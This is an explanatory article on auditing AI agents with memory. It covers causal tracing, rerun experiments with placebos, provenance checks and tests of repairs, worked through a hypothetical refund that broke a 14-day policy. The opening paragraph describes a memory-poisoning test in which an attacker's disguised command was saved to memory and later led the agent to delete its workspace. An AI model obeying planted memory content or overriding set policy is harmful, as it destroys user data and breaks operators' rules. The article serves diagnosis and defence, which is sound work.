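An audit rule specifies where to start, what to trace backward, what to trace forward, and which conditions make the path a violation. In one test, an attacker disguised a destructive command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent recalled the rule and deleted its own workspace. The audit started from the deletion, found the same command in a recalled memory, and traced that memory back to the outside message that had contained the command.

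This chain is convincing because the executed command matches the stored text. A general lesson such as reflection B leaves no such distinctive evidence, because the model could have decided on a refund without it. The graph would show that B was in the context and might mark it as an influence on the decision, but it would not show what the agent would have done without B.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on four attack scenarios covering ten types of security risk, and it reconstructed all four. They had set up the attacks themselves, so they knew what the audit should find, and they report no accuracy rate or tests on harmless runs. The audit needs detailed records of memory reads, memory writes and tool calls. If the software doesn't record how it assembled the context, the reconstructed path has a gap. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the records, and they don't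 guarantee that the audit detects everything or avoids false alarms.

### Different questions about the same refund

The answers to these questions can all be correct and still point to different parts of the same case.

| Question | Answer for the refund | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which operation was faulty? | The one that wrote reflection B without the 14-day limit | A standard for what the operation should have produced |
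| Did someone plant a record? | No | The origin of each record and signs of an attack |
| Why did the agent refund? | A and B together raised the probability from 10% to 80%, despite C | Repeated reruns with and without the memories |

A faulty operation may have no effect on the action, such as when it garbles a memory that the agent never recalls. An agent can also recall a planted record and ignore it. An accurate, honestly written memory, such as episode A, can influence a bad action. A tool that does well on one of these questions may therefore do poorly on another. MemAudit could reduce the early refunds by deleting A and B, but anyone who concluded from this that an attacker had written them would be wrong.

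### What a successful repair proves

If the shop deletes a memory and the next rerun ends without a refund, that is very weak evidence that the memory caused the refunds, since one run in five ends without a refund even when nothing has changed. Repeated reruns can account for chance, but the refunds may also stop for reasons other than the removal of a harmful memory. The search may retrieve a more cautious record in place of the deleted one, or the deletion may include harmless memories along with the harmful ones, as it did in more than a third of MeClear's cases.

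A repair can also work by counteracting the cause, just as aspirin can stop a headache that didn't come from a lack of aspirin. A firmer instruction to follow the policy could stop the refunds even while A and B remain in the context.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tests repairs by replacing one step of a failed run and rerunning everything after it. It found a small repair that worked for 42.7% of failed runs. Each successful repair shows that changing that step could have saved the run, which is useful to a developer. But changing any of several steps might save the same run, including steps that weren't at fault. For example, the support agent might have stopped if it had checked the policy again just before paying, even though the mistake began with B.

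Comparing several repairs gives better evidence of what caused an error than testing one. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studies errors that persist over a conversation by two routes, what the system writes to memory and the errors' effect on later questions. Repairing the memory route removed more of the error than repairing the question route, and repairing both removed nearly all of it. The comparison shows how much each route contributed, which testing only the combined repair would not have shown.

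Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to rewrite Mem0's prompts, the written instructions that control how it extracts, updates and uses memories. After three rounds on three long conversations, accuracy on seven others rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. A version that rewrote the prompts without diagnoses lowered accuracy to 44.73%. However, that version saw only the final answering step and had to rewrite all three prompts at once, so some of the gap may come from unnecessary changes to prompts that already worked. The gain with diagnoses shows that they were useful on average, but many were probably wrong, and the gain doesn't confirm any particular one. Diagnosing each failure took about 490,000 tokens and 1.3 minutes.

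### Investigating the refund

An investigator can combine these methods for task 4471, the refund for the parcel that was six days late. She first recovers the context: the saved text, the model version, the sampling settings and the result of the tracking search. She then checks that nobody has altered the log and that no manager had approved an exception to the 14-day rule. If both are true, she can conclude that the refund broke the policy, and that A, B and C were in the context while episode D was not. She can't yet conclude that any of them influenced the agent.

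Next, she runs the unchanged context 100 times. Suppose the agent refunds in 80 of them, which puts the true rate between about 71% and 87%. The refund was then a typical response to this context. If the agent had refunded in only two, either the original refund was a rare outcome or the rerun differs from the original, for example in model version. If she also needs to restore files and tools, she can repeat the recorded steps from the beginning. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, states rebuilt this way matched the live run in all 24 cases, while many of the restored copies did not.

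She then changes the memories and runs each version 100 times. The results below are invented, and the first five rows match the earlier examples.

| Change to the context | Refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Without episode A | 78 |
| Without reflection B | 76 |
| Without note C | 95 |
| Without A and B | 10 |
| A and B replaced with an unrelated episode and lesson | 12 |
| B corrected to mention the 14-day limit, A unchanged | 35 |

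She may conclude from the removals that A and B together made the refund likely, that either alone was enough, and that C made it less likely. She still can't tell whether the model relied on A or B in the original run.

The unrelated episode and lesson are placebos. The refund rate stays near 10% with them in place, so she may conclude that the content of A and B matters, not just the presence of past experience in the context. Another test keeps B's wording but changes its stated source, for instance from a lesson the agent learned to a customer's suggestion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models corrected identical false claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when they appeared in the model's own reasoning. If changing B's source lowers the refund rate, part of B's influence comes from its apparent authority.

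The last row of the table shows why fixing an error by correcting a memory is imperfect evidence that the memory caused it. Deleting B prevents only 4 refunds in 100, while correcting it prevents 45. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the new wording, which prevents refunds even though A is still there.

The investigator then checks the provenance record, which shows that a model wrote B from episodes A and G and that employee 17 approved it. If the parcels in both episodes were more than 14 days late, the model dropped the condition that had made those refunds correct. If one of those refunds was also issued too early, the problem began before B was written, and she has to examine that case too. She reruns the model that writes reflections to see how often it produces the same rule from the same episodes. She also searches for copies, since the original entry may no longer be the only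 source, as Yang and colleagues saw with planted text in *MemoryDojo*. She may then conclude where the rule came from and which process could produce it again. To say that the employee's approval made a difference, she would also have to show that the software would not have used B without it.

Finally, the shop tries a repair, adding the 14-day limit to B and the length of the delay to A. The investigator tests it on requests that weren't used to choose it, including parcels with different delays, customers entitled to a refund, and unrelated questions. Suppose early refunds fall from 64% to 5%, while refunds for parcels more than 14 days late stay at about 90%. She may conclude that the repair prevents this kind of mistake without making the agent refuse legitimate refunds. If refunds for those late parcels had also fallen, the repair would have made the agent more reluctant to give refunds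 in general instead of teaching it the rule. Her account of what influenced the refund in task 4471 still depends on the removals and placebos, because the repair could have worked even if that account were wrong.
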